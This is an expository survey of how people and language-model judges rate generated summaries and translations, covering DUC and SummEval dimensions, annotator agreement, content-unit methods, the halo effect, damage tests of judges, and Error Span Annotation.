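The ratings draw on the Document Understanding Conferences (DUC), a series of tests that NIST ran from 2001. In 2005, systems had to answer a complex question in at most 250 words, using 25 to 50 news articles. One question was how American tobacco companies had tried to expand abroad. People needed about five hours to write each summary.

NIST's assessors rated content and readability separately. They answered five questions about readability, down from seven in *An Introduction to DUC-2004*. The definitions below paraphrase Dang's in *Overview of DUC 2005*.

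| Quality | What a good summary has |
|---|---|
| Grammaticality | No obviously ungrammatical sentences, capitalisation errors or stray formatting that make it hard to read |
| Non-redundancy | No needless repetition of sentences or facts, or of a name where a pronoun would do |
| Referential clarity | Pronouns and names that readers can easily connect to a person or thing with a clear role in the story |
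| Focus | Only sentences that relate to the rest of the summary |
| Structure and coherence | Sentences that build on one another instead of forming a heap of related information |

The content rating, called responsiveness, measured how much of the requested information a summary supplied. Assessors were supposed to lower the rating for bad writing only where it obscured the information.

One assessor judged all the summaries on each topic, so there are no agreement figures for the five questions. For 20 topics, a second assessor also rated content. The two assessors often rated the same summary differently, but their average ratings for the automatic systems had a correlation of 0.82.

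A system's readability and content scores can differ widely, as NIST's own baseline shows. The baseline copied the opening of the most recent article. Dang's *Overview of DUC 2006* reports that it ranked first of 35 systems for structure and coherence, scoring 4.22 against 3.28 for the runner-up, but second to last for content.

The readability questions were harder to tell apart. In *Automatic Evaluation of Linguistic Quality in Multi-Document Summarization*, Pitler, Louis and Nenkova (2010) found a rank correlation of 0.89 between the 2006 systems' ratings for referential clarity and focus, and of 0.80 between focus and structure. They think people probably can't judge one aspect while ignoring the rest. But these correlations, like those that cast doubt on adequacy and fluency in 2007, are between systems' average ratings, not ratings of individual summaries.

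In 2006, the assessors also gave each summary an overall rating after finishing all the separate ratings, without looking back at them. NIST asked for a gut reaction, and many found it helpful to ask how much they would pay for the summary. One summary about global warming received a 5 overall despite a 3 for content, which Dang attributes to its readability.

Dang then used linear regression to estimate how the separate ratings related to each assessor's overall rating. A weight of 0.70 for content means that one extra point for it was associated with 0.70 extra points overall, if the other ratings stayed the same. The table shows three of the six weights for four of the ten assessors.

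| Assessor | Content | Structure and coherence | Referential clarity | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0.73 | −0.05 | 0.16 | 48% |
| A | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 73% |
| B | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 75% |
| G | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 39% |

Assessor F seems to have cared mainly about content, and assessor G mainly about structure. Part of the difference may come from the topics, since each assessor judged different ones. Qualities that rise and fall together are also hard to separate with regression. Still, regression is a way to estimate what an annotator rewards without asking them.

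### From five questions to four dimensions

Later researchers regrouped the DUC questions. *MeanSum* (2018) treats all five as aspects of fluency. *Newsroom* (2018) uses informativeness and relevance to rate meaning, and fluency and coherence to rate writing. Neither scheme has a separate rating for whether the summary is true to its source.

That omission became hard to defend once systems began writing their own sentences instead of copying sentences from the source. *Neural Text Summarization* (Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues, 2019) found factual inconsistencies in 60 of 200 summaries from such systems. One summary misidentified a teacher who had tackled a gunman as the gunman. In a separate experiment, five people rated each summary for relevance, consistency, fluency and coherence. *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) adopted the same four dimensions and expanded the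 definitions, taking some of the wording from DUC.

| Dimension | What the annotator judges | What the annotator should penalise |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | All the sentences together | A heap of related facts with no structure |
| Consistency | Whether the article supports every statement | Contradictions and invented facts |
| Fluency | Each sentence individually | Bad grammar, capitalisation and formatting |
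| Relevance | Whether the summary selects the important content | Repetition and unnecessary information |

DUC's question about repetition became part of relevance. Its question about unclear references has no obvious place in the new scheme, which causes trouble in a summary like this invented one:

> The mayor met the chief engineer to discuss the cracked bridge. He expects it to reopen on Friday.

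Suppose the article says the engineer made the forecast. An annotator who takes "he" to mean the mayor will find a false statement and lower the consistency rating. Another may notice that "he" could be either man and lower the coherence rating because the sentences don't fit together clearly. The definitions allow annotators to lower either rating, or both, for this pronoun. Each sentence is fluent, and the content may well be relevant.

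### What SummEval found

Fabbri and colleagues collected ratings of summaries that 16 systems produced for 100 articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Five crowd workers and three experts rated every summary, making 12,800 sets of four ratings. The crowd workers lived in the United States, Britain or Australia and had good records on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The experts had written about summarization, two in academic papers and one in an undergraduate thesis. Both groups had the same instructions and saw each article with five summaries at a time, including the reference summary published with the article.

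| Ratings | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 0.492 |
| Experts, first round | 0.413 |
| Experts, second round | 0.713 |

In the second round, experts rechecked their ratings wherever any two differed by more than two points. If two of the three experts were within a point of each other, only the third rechecked. Otherwise, all three did. They could see and discuss one another's ratings, though the researchers encouraged them to remain critical.

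This alpha uses squared differences, so rechecking outliers has an especially large effect on it. If three experts give 5, 5 and 1, the squared differences between pairs add up to 32. If the third expert changes the 1 to a 4, the total falls to 2. A few corrections can therefore raise alpha considerably. Some of them were surely justified, since anyone can overlook a false statement. But the second-round ratings weren't independent, so 0.713 doesn't measure how well three new experts would agree if they worked alone.

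The crowd workers agreed with one another better than the experts did in the first round, yet Fabbri and colleagues found a correlation close to zero between the two groups' average ratings. Random error can't easily explain this. The reliability of an average of n annotators is roughly:

reliability of the average = n × alpha / (1 + (n − 1) × alpha)

This gives 0.83 for five crowd workers and 0.68 for three experts in the first round. If both groups had measured the same thing with only random errors, their averages should have correlated at about the square root of 0.83 × 0.68, or 0.75. A correlation near zero suggests that the two groups were responding to different things.

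The spread of the crowd workers' ratings was similar across all four dimensions. Fabbri and colleagues suggest that workers didn't distinguish the dimensions enough and let their overall impression influence every rating, which would be a halo effect. If five workers each give a summary one overall score and enter it for all four dimensions, they can agree quite well without having judged consistency.

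Three of the study's summaries, all about a guard who slipped outside Buckingham Palace, illustrate the difference. The table shows average ratings.

| Summary | Annotators | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well written | Experts | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| | Crowd | 3.4 | 3.8 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| Unclear pronouns, factual errors | Experts | 2.7 | 2.0 | 4.7 | 3.7 |
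| | Crowd | 3.2 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 4.0 |
| Accurate but repetitive | Experts | 3.3 | 5.0 | 1.7 | 4.3 |
| | Crowd | 3.0 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 3.2 |

The second summary introduces a tourist who filmed the incident and then continues with "he lost his footing", as though the tourist had slipped. The experts gave it low ratings for coherence and consistency, but 4.7 for fluency. The crowd rated it the same as the first summary for fluency and higher for relevance.

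The third summary repeats that the guard dropped his rifle and ends a sentence with "camera camera camera". The crowd rated its factual consistency 3.2, while the experts rated it 5.0. Fabbri and colleagues conclude that the crowd wrongly treated the repetition as a problem of factual consistency. The crowd's ratings support this only weakly. This summary's lowest crowd rating was for fluency, and the crowd rated it 0.6 lower than the first summary on both fluency and consistency. The workers may have disliked the summary and lowered all their ratings.

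The experts didn't quite follow the instructions either. The instructions count repetition against relevance, but the experts gave this summary 4.3 for relevance and 1.7 for fluency. That was reasonable, since a word repeated three times makes a sentence ungrammatical, but it means even the experts relied partly on unwritten rules. They may also have ignored an instruction to penalise capitalisation errors. The study prints all three summaries in lower case, and if the experts saw them that way, they didn't apply that instruction when they gave the first one 5.0 for fluency.

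Repetition is still hard to assign to one rating in newer work. *Benchmarking Abstractive Summarisation* (2025), a study of Norwegian news summaries, defines fluency as the quality of individual sentences but reports whole sentences repeated more than ten times as a fluency problem. Its volunteers chose between two summaries, with instructions to base their choice on relevance first, consistency second and fluency last.

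The examples make the experts' ratings look more valid than the crowd's, but the researchers chose those examples. The near-zero correlation alone would fit equally well with experts who were consistently wrong.

### Agreement on each dimension

Agreement differs widely between dimensions, which a single alpha for all the ratings hides. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) recalculated agreement on the SummEval ratings with a distance that treats the five points of the scale as ranks. For experts, alpha was 0.798 for consistency, 0.588 for fluency and 0.398 for relevance. Coherence fell between consistency and relevance.

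Even if the alpha for coherence had been as high as the one for consistency, the four alphas would average only 0.65, below the 0.713 reported for the experts' ratings as a whole. The different distance measure may explain part of the gap. Pooling the dimensions may explain more, if the 0.713 was calculated that way. Experts usually rated consistency higher than coherence, and a pooled alpha counts this predictable difference as agreement. Developers who collect ratings on several dimensions should therefore report alpha for each dimension.

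The crowd workers' alphas were all between 0.48 and 0.51, and their ratings were distributed in much the same way on every dimension. They agreed with one another more than the experts did on relevance, but agreement between crowd workers and experts never exceeded 0.247.

An experiment by Kryściński and colleagues helps explain why relevance is so difficult. Five people summarized each of 100 articles, which averaged 16.6 sentences, and highlighted the sentences they had used. In a second version of the task, the summary had to answer three questions that other people had written for each article.

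| Sentences per article chosen by | No questions | Three questions |
|---|---|---|
| At least one person | 5.41 | 4.52 |
| At least three people | 0.63 | 1.39 |
| All five people | 0.03 | 0.25 |

Without the questions, a typical article had less than one sentence that most people considered important enough to use. The questions more than doubled that number. An annotator can't rate relevance reliably without knowing what the reader wants. Chatbot users normally ask for something specific, so relevance may be easier to judge in a chatbot response than in a general news summary, at least when the request is clear.

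The high agreement on consistency should also be read with caution, because most summaries scored near the top of the scale. The results list 17 sets of summaries, two of them from versions of the same system. Experts gave 12 of the 17 sets an average of at least 4.8 for consistency, and 13 an average of at least 4.7 for fluency. Average coherence ratings varied more, from 2.28 to 4.18.

Several of the systems copied whole sentences from the article, which almost guarantees consistency. Two others, with averages of 3.27 and 3.40, account for many of the clear failures. The alpha of 0.798 therefore mainly shows that experts, after rechecking their largest disagreements, could agree on which summaries had serious factual problems. It is much weaker evidence that they could rank two mostly accurate summaries.

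Averages near the top of the scale also make good systems hard to tell apart. For consistency, T5 averaged 4.93 and a baseline that copied the first three sentences averaged 4.98. Each average comes from 300 ratings, so the difference is about 15 points in total, which four or five very low ratings could produce. An average of 4.88 could mean that 12 summaries in 100 received a 4 or that three received a 1, which would be much worse for a chatbot that gives medical advice. These systems date from 2017 to 2019, and current chatbots write better, so their scores on a five-point fluency scale would be even harder to tell apart.

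Haldar and Hockenmaier also had three open-weight language models rate the summaries, three times each with the same prompt. The models' repeated ratings agreed least on fluency. Their agreement with the experts was also poor on fluency, and sometimes negative. The highest agreement with the experts was 0.726, by Qwen 3 on consistency. When the models chose between two chatbots' conversations, their repeated answers agreed even less, and Qwen 3 gave the same answer in all three runs only 61.3% of the time. People didn't agree very well on these choices either, with an alpha of 0.478. These models are well behind current ones, so the exact figures may be out of date, but the differences between dimensions are a good reason to test a model judge on each dimension separately.

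### Breaking a dimension into checkable units

Researchers can list the facts a good summary should contain and check whether each is there, instead of asking for one rating of relevance. The Pyramid method, which Columbia University led at DUC in 2005 and 2006, starts from several human summaries of the same material. Annotators identify the pieces of information in them, called content units, and give more weight to units that appear in more of the summaries. They then look for the same units in a system's summary, even if it words them differently.

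Suppose four people summarize an article about a bridge. All four mention that it has closed, three mention that it will reopen on Friday, and one mentions the cracks. If each fact is worth one point for every person who included it, a summary that mentions the closure and the cracks scores 5 out of 8 points. The weights account for disagreement about what matters, so each annotator doesn't have to settle it. The main drawback is that people have to write several good summaries for every article.

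Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, simplified the method by using one reference summary and smaller units. The researchers wrote the units themselves. Each of these atomic content units contains one fact and just enough context to understand it. For the reference "The bridge closed on Monday after engineers found cracks", the units might be:

- The bridge closed.
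- The bridge closed on Monday.
- Engineers found cracks.

Crowd workers who had passed a qualification test then decided whether each unit was present in a system's summary, with the reference in view for context. The basic score is the share of units present:

score = units found in the summary / all units

A long summary can collect more units simply by including more material, so there is also a version that penalises summaries longer than the reference:

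adjusted score = score × e^(min(0, (1 − summary length / reference length) / c))

The constant c controls the strength of the penalty, and the researchers chose it so that scores no longer correlated with length. With c set to 2, for example, a 75-word summary that contains 80% of the units from a 50-word reference would have an adjusted score of 0.62.

The resulting collection, RoSE, covers 2,500 documents and 28 systems, with about 22,000 scored summaries. Alpha was 0.753 for individual units and 0.757 for whole summaries. Liu and colleagues compare this agreement with 0.66 for RealSumm, an earlier collection that also used Pyramid-inspired units, and 0.49 for SummEval's crowd workers. Crowd workers can evidently agree much more closely when the question is narrow, although answering yes or no about one fact is also a different task from rating a whole summary.

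The alpha measures agreement only on matching units. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that two people might write different units for the same reference, but argue that this shouldn't favour any system, because annotators check every summary against the same list. The reference is a bigger problem. SummEval's experts gave the reference summaries an average of 3.77 for relevance, lower than the 4.14 they gave the first three sentences of the article. A summary gets no credit for an important fact that the reference omits, and a false statement lowers its score only through the length penalty. *PreSumm* (2025) nevertheless uses these scores as the standard for a model that predicts how well systems will summarize a document, so the model's predictions depend on what the reference writers chose to include.

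A more serious problem with open ratings is that annotators who think they are judging whether a summary covers an article may be rewarding length. Liu and colleagues compared four ways of evaluating summaries and found almost no correlation between scores based on a reference and scores from judging the summary directly. The direct scores correlated strongly with annotators' general preferences, which didn't depend on the article and favoured longer summaries.

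The natural unit for judging consistency is a statement in the summary, which an annotator can check against the article. *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (2021) also classifies what is wrong with a false or unsupported statement. FRANK has seven categories, which *FRSUM* (2022) lists by name. The invented examples below assume an article in which the council closed a bridge on Monday because an engineer had found cracks.

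| Where the error lies | Category | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Within one statement | Relation | The council opened the bridge. |
| | Entity | The army closed the bridge. |
| | Circumstance | The council closed the bridge on Thursday. |
| Between statements | Coreference | The mayor spoke to reporters. He had found the cracks. |
| | Discourse link | The bridge cracked because the council closed it. |
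| Impossible to verify | Outside the article | Repairs will cost two million pounds. |
| | Grammatical | The bridge council cracks closing Monday. |

*Questioning the Validity of Summarization Datasets and Improving Their Factual Consistency* (2022) reports that the FRANK collection contains 2,250 summaries labelled in this way. It also found that three automatic measures of consistency generally did worst on errors between statements. Haldar and Hockenmaier cite FRANK as an example of a collection where agreement fell below the usual thresholds, so detailed categories haven't solved the reliability problem in either summarization or translation. *FRSUM* merged the coreference, discourse-link and grammatical categories into "other" because such errors were rare.

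FRANK's categories also overlap with several of SummEval's dimensions. An unclear pronoun could count against coherence in SummEval, and an ungrammatical sentence against fluency, but both can be factual errors in FRANK. This is defensible because readers can't verify a sentence they can't understand. But breaking a dimension into smaller units still doesn't determine which errors belong to it.

Consistency is the rating best suited to being split into separate checks, because annotators can compare each statement with the article. They can check relevance only after someone has decided which facts matter, which is what people disagree about most. For fluency, annotators can mark individual grammatical errors, as they do in MQM, but they have more trouble with sentences that are correct but awkward.

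Coherence is the hardest of the four ratings to check. Annotators can check whether each pronoun has a clear referent, but a summary can pass that test and still present accurate, relevant facts in a baffling order, with no single sentence to mark as wrong. Developers still can't safely drop coherence, because in the 2006 regressions the question on structure and coherence had the largest weight of the five readability questions for eight of the ten assessors.

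## Whether the named dimensions can be judged separately

Annotators may struggle to judge one quality without being swayed by another, even when the two are clearly different. Ratings of supposedly different qualities are often correlated, as adequacy and fluency were in 2007, and SummEval's crowd workers rated all four dimensions in much the same way. A deciding-dimension question assumes that annotators can tell the qualities apart, so developers need to know what causes these correlations.

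### Three reasons for a correlation

Suppose annotators rate 200 translations for adequacy and fluency, and the two sets of ratings have a correlation of 0.7. The translations themselves may explain the correlation, because better systems usually get more of the meaning right and also write better English, and easy sentences tend to come out both adequate and fluent. If so, the ratings are accurate, and adequacy and fluency vary together in these 200 translations.

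Poor fluency can also reduce a translation's adequacy, as when garbled English hides the meaning. A rater who scores both low in that case is rating accurately. Adequacy usually has less effect on fluency, since translating a day of the week wrongly doesn't make the sentence ungrammatical.

Finally, annotators may let an overall impression influence both ratings. Unlike the other two explanations, this halo effect means some of the ratings are wrong.

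Pooling ratings from several people can raise the correlation between two dimensions. If a strict annotator gives mostly 2s on both dimensions and a lenient one gives mostly 4s, the pooled ratings will correlate even if each annotator judges the dimensions independently. Adjusting for each annotator's strictness, as Direct Assessment does, largely removes this effect.

### The halo effect

The psychologist Edward Thorndike named the halo effect in 1920, in *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings*. Army officers had rated their men on qualities such as physique, intelligence, leadership and character. For one group of three raters, physique correlated on average at 0.31 with intelligence, 0.39 with leadership and 0.28 with character. Thorndike thought these correlations were too high and too even. Officers seemed to decide whether a man was good in general, then adjust every rating to match.

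The evenness of the correlations suggests a halo, because real links between qualities would probably vary more in strength. But correlations can't prove it. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) point out in *The Halo Effect* that people with pleasant personalities might really be better looking on average, so they tested the effect with an experiment.

Each of 118 students watched one of two filmed interviews with the same college instructor, a Belgian who spoke English with a fairly strong accent. In one he was warm and said he enjoyed class discussion. In the other he was cold and said he gave weekly quizzes because he couldn't trust students to do the reading. Asked to rate on an eight-point scale how much they would like him as a teacher, students who saw the warm version gave him an average of 5.48, and those who saw the cold version gave him 3.18.

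The students then rated his appearance, mannerisms and accent. Most who saw the warm version found his appearance and mannerisms appealing, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. The warm group split about evenly on his accent, but a large majority of the cold group found it irritating.

He might simply have smiled more in the warm interview. To check, Nisbett and Wilson showed the films without sound to another 34 students, who rated his appearance and mannerisms almost the same in both. The silent films couldn't show whether his accent had changed, so the evidence on accent is a little weaker.

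Most students who were asked denied that how much they liked him had affected their other ratings. Those who saw the cold version tended to believe that his looks, mannerisms and accent had made them dislike him.

The students didn't judge these features separately, even though they could see and hear everything they needed to do so. Disliking a person may well influence judgment more than disliking a paragraph does, so we can't assume that a clumsy sentence has the same effect on someone checking its facts. But researchers can test texts in the same way, by changing one quality, keeping the others constant and seeing which ratings change.

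### Damaging one quality on purpose

Suppose one group of annotators rates 50 good translations. A second group rates copies that each contain one wrong fact in perfect English, such as "Thursday" for "Friday". A third group rates copies with a slip of grammar that leaves the meaning clear, such as "stay" for "stays". In this invented example, the average ratings out of 5 are:

| Version | Adequacy | Fluency |
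|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 4.6 | 4.5 |
| One wrong fact | 2.6 | 4.1 |
| One slip of grammar | 4.4 | 3.0 |

The wrong facts lowered adequacy by 2.0 points and fluency by 0.4, so the spillover was 20% of the intended effect. A wrong day doesn't make the English worse, so this looks like a halo effect. The grammar mistakes lowered fluency by 1.5 points and adequacy by 0.2, a spillover of 13%. That result is harder to interpret, because some readers may have had trouble understanding the damaged sentences. Wrong facts in good English are therefore a cleaner test of the halo effect than bad grammar.

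Separate groups matter because annotators who saw both versions of a sentence would notice the change and could guess which rating to lower. The test should also include harmless edits, to check whether editing alone makes a text seem worse.

In *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics*, Sai, Dixit and colleagues (2021) wrote 34 templates for this kind of damage, covering 18 criteria in translation, summarization and four other tasks. One template swaps names, changing "Cameron is the director of Titanic" to "Kate is the director of Titanic". They also made harmless changes, such as replacing "delicious" with "tasty". They used these edits to test automatic metrics, but the same edits would work for testing annotators.

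### Shared names and different meanings

The damage test requires definitions that make clear which ratings should change. A grammatical error should lower the fluency rating if fluency includes grammar, but annotators can't tell from the name alone whether it does.

*Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation* (Howcroft, Belz and colleagues, 2020) examined 165 papers on computer-generated text, published over two decades at specialist conferences. The papers reported 478 evaluations and used 204 names for the qualities they measured. Howcroft and colleagues grouped the evaluations by what the researchers seemed to have measured and found 71 distinct criteria. "Fluency" had 15 different meanings, "readability" 10 and "coherence" 8. Some researchers used "fluency" for grammar alone, and others for how human the text seemed or for both its form and its content. Just over half the papers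 defined none of their criteria.

The count of 15 is uncertain. When nine of the researchers classified criteria independently in a trial, their agreement (alpha) was only 0.12, and it was 0.25 for the five who agreed best. The researchers revised their guidelines afterwards, but many papers gave too little information to be sure what annotators had judged. The low agreement supports the main complaint, since specialists who had studied the papers closely often couldn't tell which criterion had been used.

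Some correlations between dimensions may come from how the questions are worded. Howcroft and colleagues found 50 prompts that mentioned at least two criteria, for example by explaining fluency as being grammatical and readable. Annotators who rate grammar and then fluency under that definition are partly rating grammar twice, so their two ratings should correlate.

Belz, Mille and Howcroft (2020), in *Disentangling the properties of human evaluation methods*, proposed a scheme for classifying criteria so that researchers can see which evaluations are comparable. Howcroft and colleagues used it to organise their 71 criteria. It distinguishes correctness from goodness, and form from content. It also separates criteria that concern the text in its own right from those that compare it with the input or with something outside both. Several qualities from earlier sections fit into it like this:

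| Quality | Correctness or goodness | Form or content | Judged against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | Correctness | Form | The text alone |
| Elegance of style | Goodness | Form | The text alone |
| Adequacy of a translation | Correctness | Content | The input |
| Relevance of a summary | Goodness | Content | The input |
| Truth of a chatbot's answer | Correctness | Content | Outside facts |

Adequacy and truth differ only in the last column, which helps explain why people use "accuracy" for both. The last column also shows what annotators need to see. They can rate grammar without the source text, and hiding the source keeps translation errors from affecting their grammar ratings. *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021) provides a standard form for recording how researchers ran an evaluation, with multiple-choice answers where possible.

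### Language models under the damage test

*Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) applied the damage test to language models. The researchers first noticed that GPT-3.5's ratings of SummEval summaries were much more alike across the four dimensions than the human experts' ratings were. Its ratings for one dimension sometimes matched the experts' ratings for a different dimension better than their ratings for the same one.

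To decide which ratings should change when a text is damaged, the researchers read about 300 papers and arranged 11 qualities in a hierarchy. A grammatical error, for example, should lower the ratings for grammaticality and for the broader qualities that include it, such as fluency and readability, but not for coherence. They then used GPT-4 to damage 1,000 texts in 18 ways and recruited 40 people to judge which qualities the damage affected in a sample of the texts. When people had detailed definitions, their judgments matched the hierarchy in up to 94.4% of cases. This shows the hierarchy is sensible, but deciding which qualities an edit damaged is easier than rating each quality separately in ordinary work.

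The table shows how much four kinds of damage lowered GPT-3.5's average scores. Higher scores for "contradiction" and "unsupported claims" mean fewer of these faults.

| Damage | Grammaticality | Fluency | Coherence | Contradiction | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelt words | 3.65 | 3.27 | 1.16 | 1.22 | 0.48 |
| Facts that conflict with the source | 2.78 | 2.80 | 2.91 | 3.68 | 3.41 |
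| Added details the source doesn't support | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 1.18 | 2.17 |
| Sentences in the wrong order | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.16 |

The clearest failure to separate the dimensions came from edits that introduced conflicting facts. In one example, a man was originally advised that other brands were better than Apple, but the edited text said he was told that Apple was the best. The new sentence was perfectly grammatical, but edits like this lowered fluency scores by 2.80 points, 76% as much as they lowered scores for contradiction. Misspelt words lowered coherence scores about a third as much as grammaticality scores, though some of that drop may be reasonable if the misspellings made the text hard to follow.

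Unsupported details affected GPT-3.5's unrelated ratings much less, with a spillover of only 12% into fluency. But its ratings barely changed when sentences were in the wrong order, even for coherence, the one rating that should have fallen. A judge can therefore fail the test either by ignoring an error or by letting it affect unrelated ratings, and a correlation between its ratings would not show which had happened.

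GPT-4 detected more of the damage than GPT-3.5 but also changed unrelated ratings more. Prometheus, a smaller model trained to evaluate text, did worst on both measures. Longer definitions made little difference, except for unfamiliar terms. The models were overly sensitive to bad grammar and contradictions even when the prompt named no criterion. Hu and colleagues also tried telling the models to consider only the named quality, having them list errors and severities first, as in MQM, and having them check their own ratings, but none of these changes helped much overall.

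Spillover also distorts the total when developers add scores together, because a contradiction that lowers five scores is counted five times. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of scoring rubrics for language models, warns more generally that having several dimensions can amplify a judge's biases, and that simple weighted sums ignore how criteria depend on one another.

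### Using different annotators

Another way to look for a halo is to have different people rate each dimension. Suppose adequacy and fluency ratings have a correlation of 0.7 when they come from the same annotator, but only 0.4 when they come from different annotators. The extra correlation must come from something within each annotator, such as a personal impression of the text or general strictness, because careless slips would weaken both correlations equally.

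This method misses any halo effect that annotators share. If everyone distrusts texts with spelling mistakes, the annotators checking facts will rate those texts too low, while the annotators checking spelling will correctly rate them low. The two sets of ratings will still correlate, even though nobody rated both qualities.

Hiding information from raters can block some of this influence. *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019) describes a competition between systems that turn structured data into English, whose organisers collected ratings of naturalness and quality separately to minimise the correlation between them. Crowd workers rating naturalness saw only the text. Those rating quality also saw the data, so they could consider factual errors. A mismatch between the text and the data therefore couldn't affect the naturalness rating, but awkward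 English could still affect the quality rating. The method is less effective for chatbot responses, because an annotator rating clarity may recognise a false claim without being shown any source.

The best way to collect ratings may also differ between dimensions. In 2021, Steen and Markert compared study designs for judging two aspects of a summary's linguistic quality, coherence and repetition, which annotators can judge without reading the article. Tang, Fabbri and colleagues (2021) report in *Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries* that Steen and Markert found rankings more reliable than rating scales for coherence but less reliable for repetition. If annotators had recorded the same overall impression under both names, we would expect one method to be better for both, so the result is modest evidence that they were judging two different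 things. Rankings may suit repetition badly because many summaries don't repeat themselves, which leaves annotators with nothing to rank.

### Removing the overall score

Researchers can also check existing ratings for a halo effect by subtracting each text's overall quality from its scores and seeing whether the remainders still correlate. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) did this with the scores that 12 language models gave 977 Brazilian student essays on five criteria, each worth up to 200 points.

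A statistical model predicts each score from the essay's overall quality, the judge's strictness and the difficulty of the criterion. Suppose it predicts that a judge will give an essay 120 for both grammar and argument, but the judge gives 160 for both, 40 points more than predicted. One essay is little evidence, but if the gaps between a judge's actual and predicted scores on the two criteria rise and fall together over hundreds of essays, the judge is probably marking whole essays up or down.

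Before this adjustment, the average correlation between a model's scores on different criteria ranged from 0.48 to 0.79, depending on the model. Afterwards it ranged from 0.15 to 0.49, with an average of 0.26 across models. Much of the original correlation therefore reflected overall quality or strictness. The remaining correlation may not all be a halo effect, since scores on closely related criteria can legitimately correlate.

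Sunkavalli also compared 11 of the models with two trained people on each of two sets of English essays. The table shows the correlations that remained.

| | Models, range | Models, median | The two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 0.07 to 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Second set | 0.27 to 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

The models appear to show less of a halo effect than the people, but the comparison depends on how the ratings are analysed. When Sunkavalli analysed the people's ratings alone, the people's figures were only 0.00 to 0.26. The combined analysis probably gave them higher figures because it estimated each essay's quality mainly from the 11 models' ratings. When a person liked an essay more than the models did, the difference stayed in that person's residuals and looked like a halo. Sunkavalli finds no credible evidence that models have a stronger halo than trained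 people, and treats the question as open.

Asking a model about each criterion in a separate call, instead of requesting all five scores at once, cut the median remaining correlation between scores by about half across six cheaper models, from 0.31 to 0.16, and lowered it for five of the six. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also has models judge one criterion at a time in its main experiments, to avoid halo effects. Separate calls can't fully solve the problem, because the model still reads the whole text each time, and a contradiction can still lower the fluency score. The drop in correlation could also come from noisier scores, so developers should check that separate calls bring each score closer to human ratings of the same quality.

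### When correlated dimensions are still useful

Sai and colleagues calculated correlations between human ratings of different criteria across several tasks. They used Kendall's tau, which is the share of text pairs ranked in the same order on both criteria minus the share ranked in opposite orders. Most values were below 0.5. The highest was 0.76, between ratings of how interesting and how enjoyable a chatbot was to talk to.

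Tau is convenient for thinking about preference labels, which also concern pairs. If we ignore ties:

share of pairs in opposite orders = (1 − tau) / 2

The two criteria give opposite rankings for 35% of text pairs when tau is 0.3, 25% when it is 0.5, and 12% when it is 0.76.

Sai and colleagues make an exception for translation, where they say a correlation of 0.69 between fluency and adequacy justifies collecting a single score. But that figure is a Pearson correlation, which is usually higher than tau for the same data. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a Pearson correlation of 0.69 corresponds to a tau of about 0.48, so fluency and adequacy would still favour different translations in about 26% of pairs.

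These percentages are rough because careless ratings create false disagreements between criteria and the halo effect hides real ones. The pairs also include texts written from different inputs, so they may not reflect the trade-offs that Lim and colleagues found within a single passage.

For a developer, the average correlation between ratings matters less than how annotators rate an answer that is good on one dimension and bad on another. Most well-written answers may also be accurate, but a reward model particularly needs correct labels for fluent answers that give the wrong drug dose and clumsy answers that give the right one. If annotators lower only the accuracy rating for a wrong dose, separate ratings are worth collecting even if they nearly always agree on other answers. But if good prose leads annotators to rate accuracy higher, the accuracy rating will be wrong in the cases the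 developer collected it for.

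## Changes of procedure that raise agreement

Researchers have also tried to raise agreement by changing what annotators do. Some changes make the same judgment easier, for instance by showing two translations together so that differences stand out. Others remove a judgment that people disagreed about, which raises agreement but leaves that question unanswered. In several procedures, annotators also see someone else's marks before making their own. Their labels are then no longer independent, and agreement may rise because people tend to stay close to an answer they have already seen, whether or not it is right. This tendency is called anchoring.

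### Dropping the categories

Error Span Annotation (ESA) removes the choice of error category. Annotators mark error spans and their severities, then rate the whole segment from 0 to 100. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) compared ESA with MQM on 207 English segments from WMT's 2023 competition, each with 13 German translations.

Annotators who choose the score themselves can avoid penalizing one mistake twice, which can happen when a formula adds up penalties. For example, one system translated "I've entered the burrata dimension" with the German verb for entering data, which made two separate words wrong. The annotator highlighted both words. A formula would have penalized two errors, but the annotator could treat them as one mistake and gave the translation 70.

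Scores from two groups of ESA annotators had a correlation of 0.48, compared with 0.28 for two groups using MQM. This comparison is biased towards ESA, because one set of MQM scores came from WMT's own evaluation, whose annotators used different software and marked about six times as many errors. A fairer test compares annotators' scores with their own scores two months later, which gave correlations of 0.40 for ESA and 0.19 for MQM. ESA annotators agreed with themselves slightly less than the two groups agreed with each other, which suggests that slips and shifting standards caused much of the disagreement.

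Removing the categories can't explain the gain directly, since they hardly affect an MQM score. Kocmi and colleagues suspect that MQM annotators skipped minor errors to avoid classifying them. The researchers also replaced parts of some translations with random words. ESA annotators gave the damaged version a lower score in 86% of cases, compared with 78% for MQM annotators, but they highlighted the damage only 56% of the time, compared with 76% for MQM.

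ESA is also cheaper. A typical annotator needed 34 seconds per segment with ESA and 49 with MQM, and the MQM specialists earned twice as much per hour. Kocmi and colleagues accept the loss of error categories because they want to compare systems, and they point out that someone can classify the highlighted errors later.

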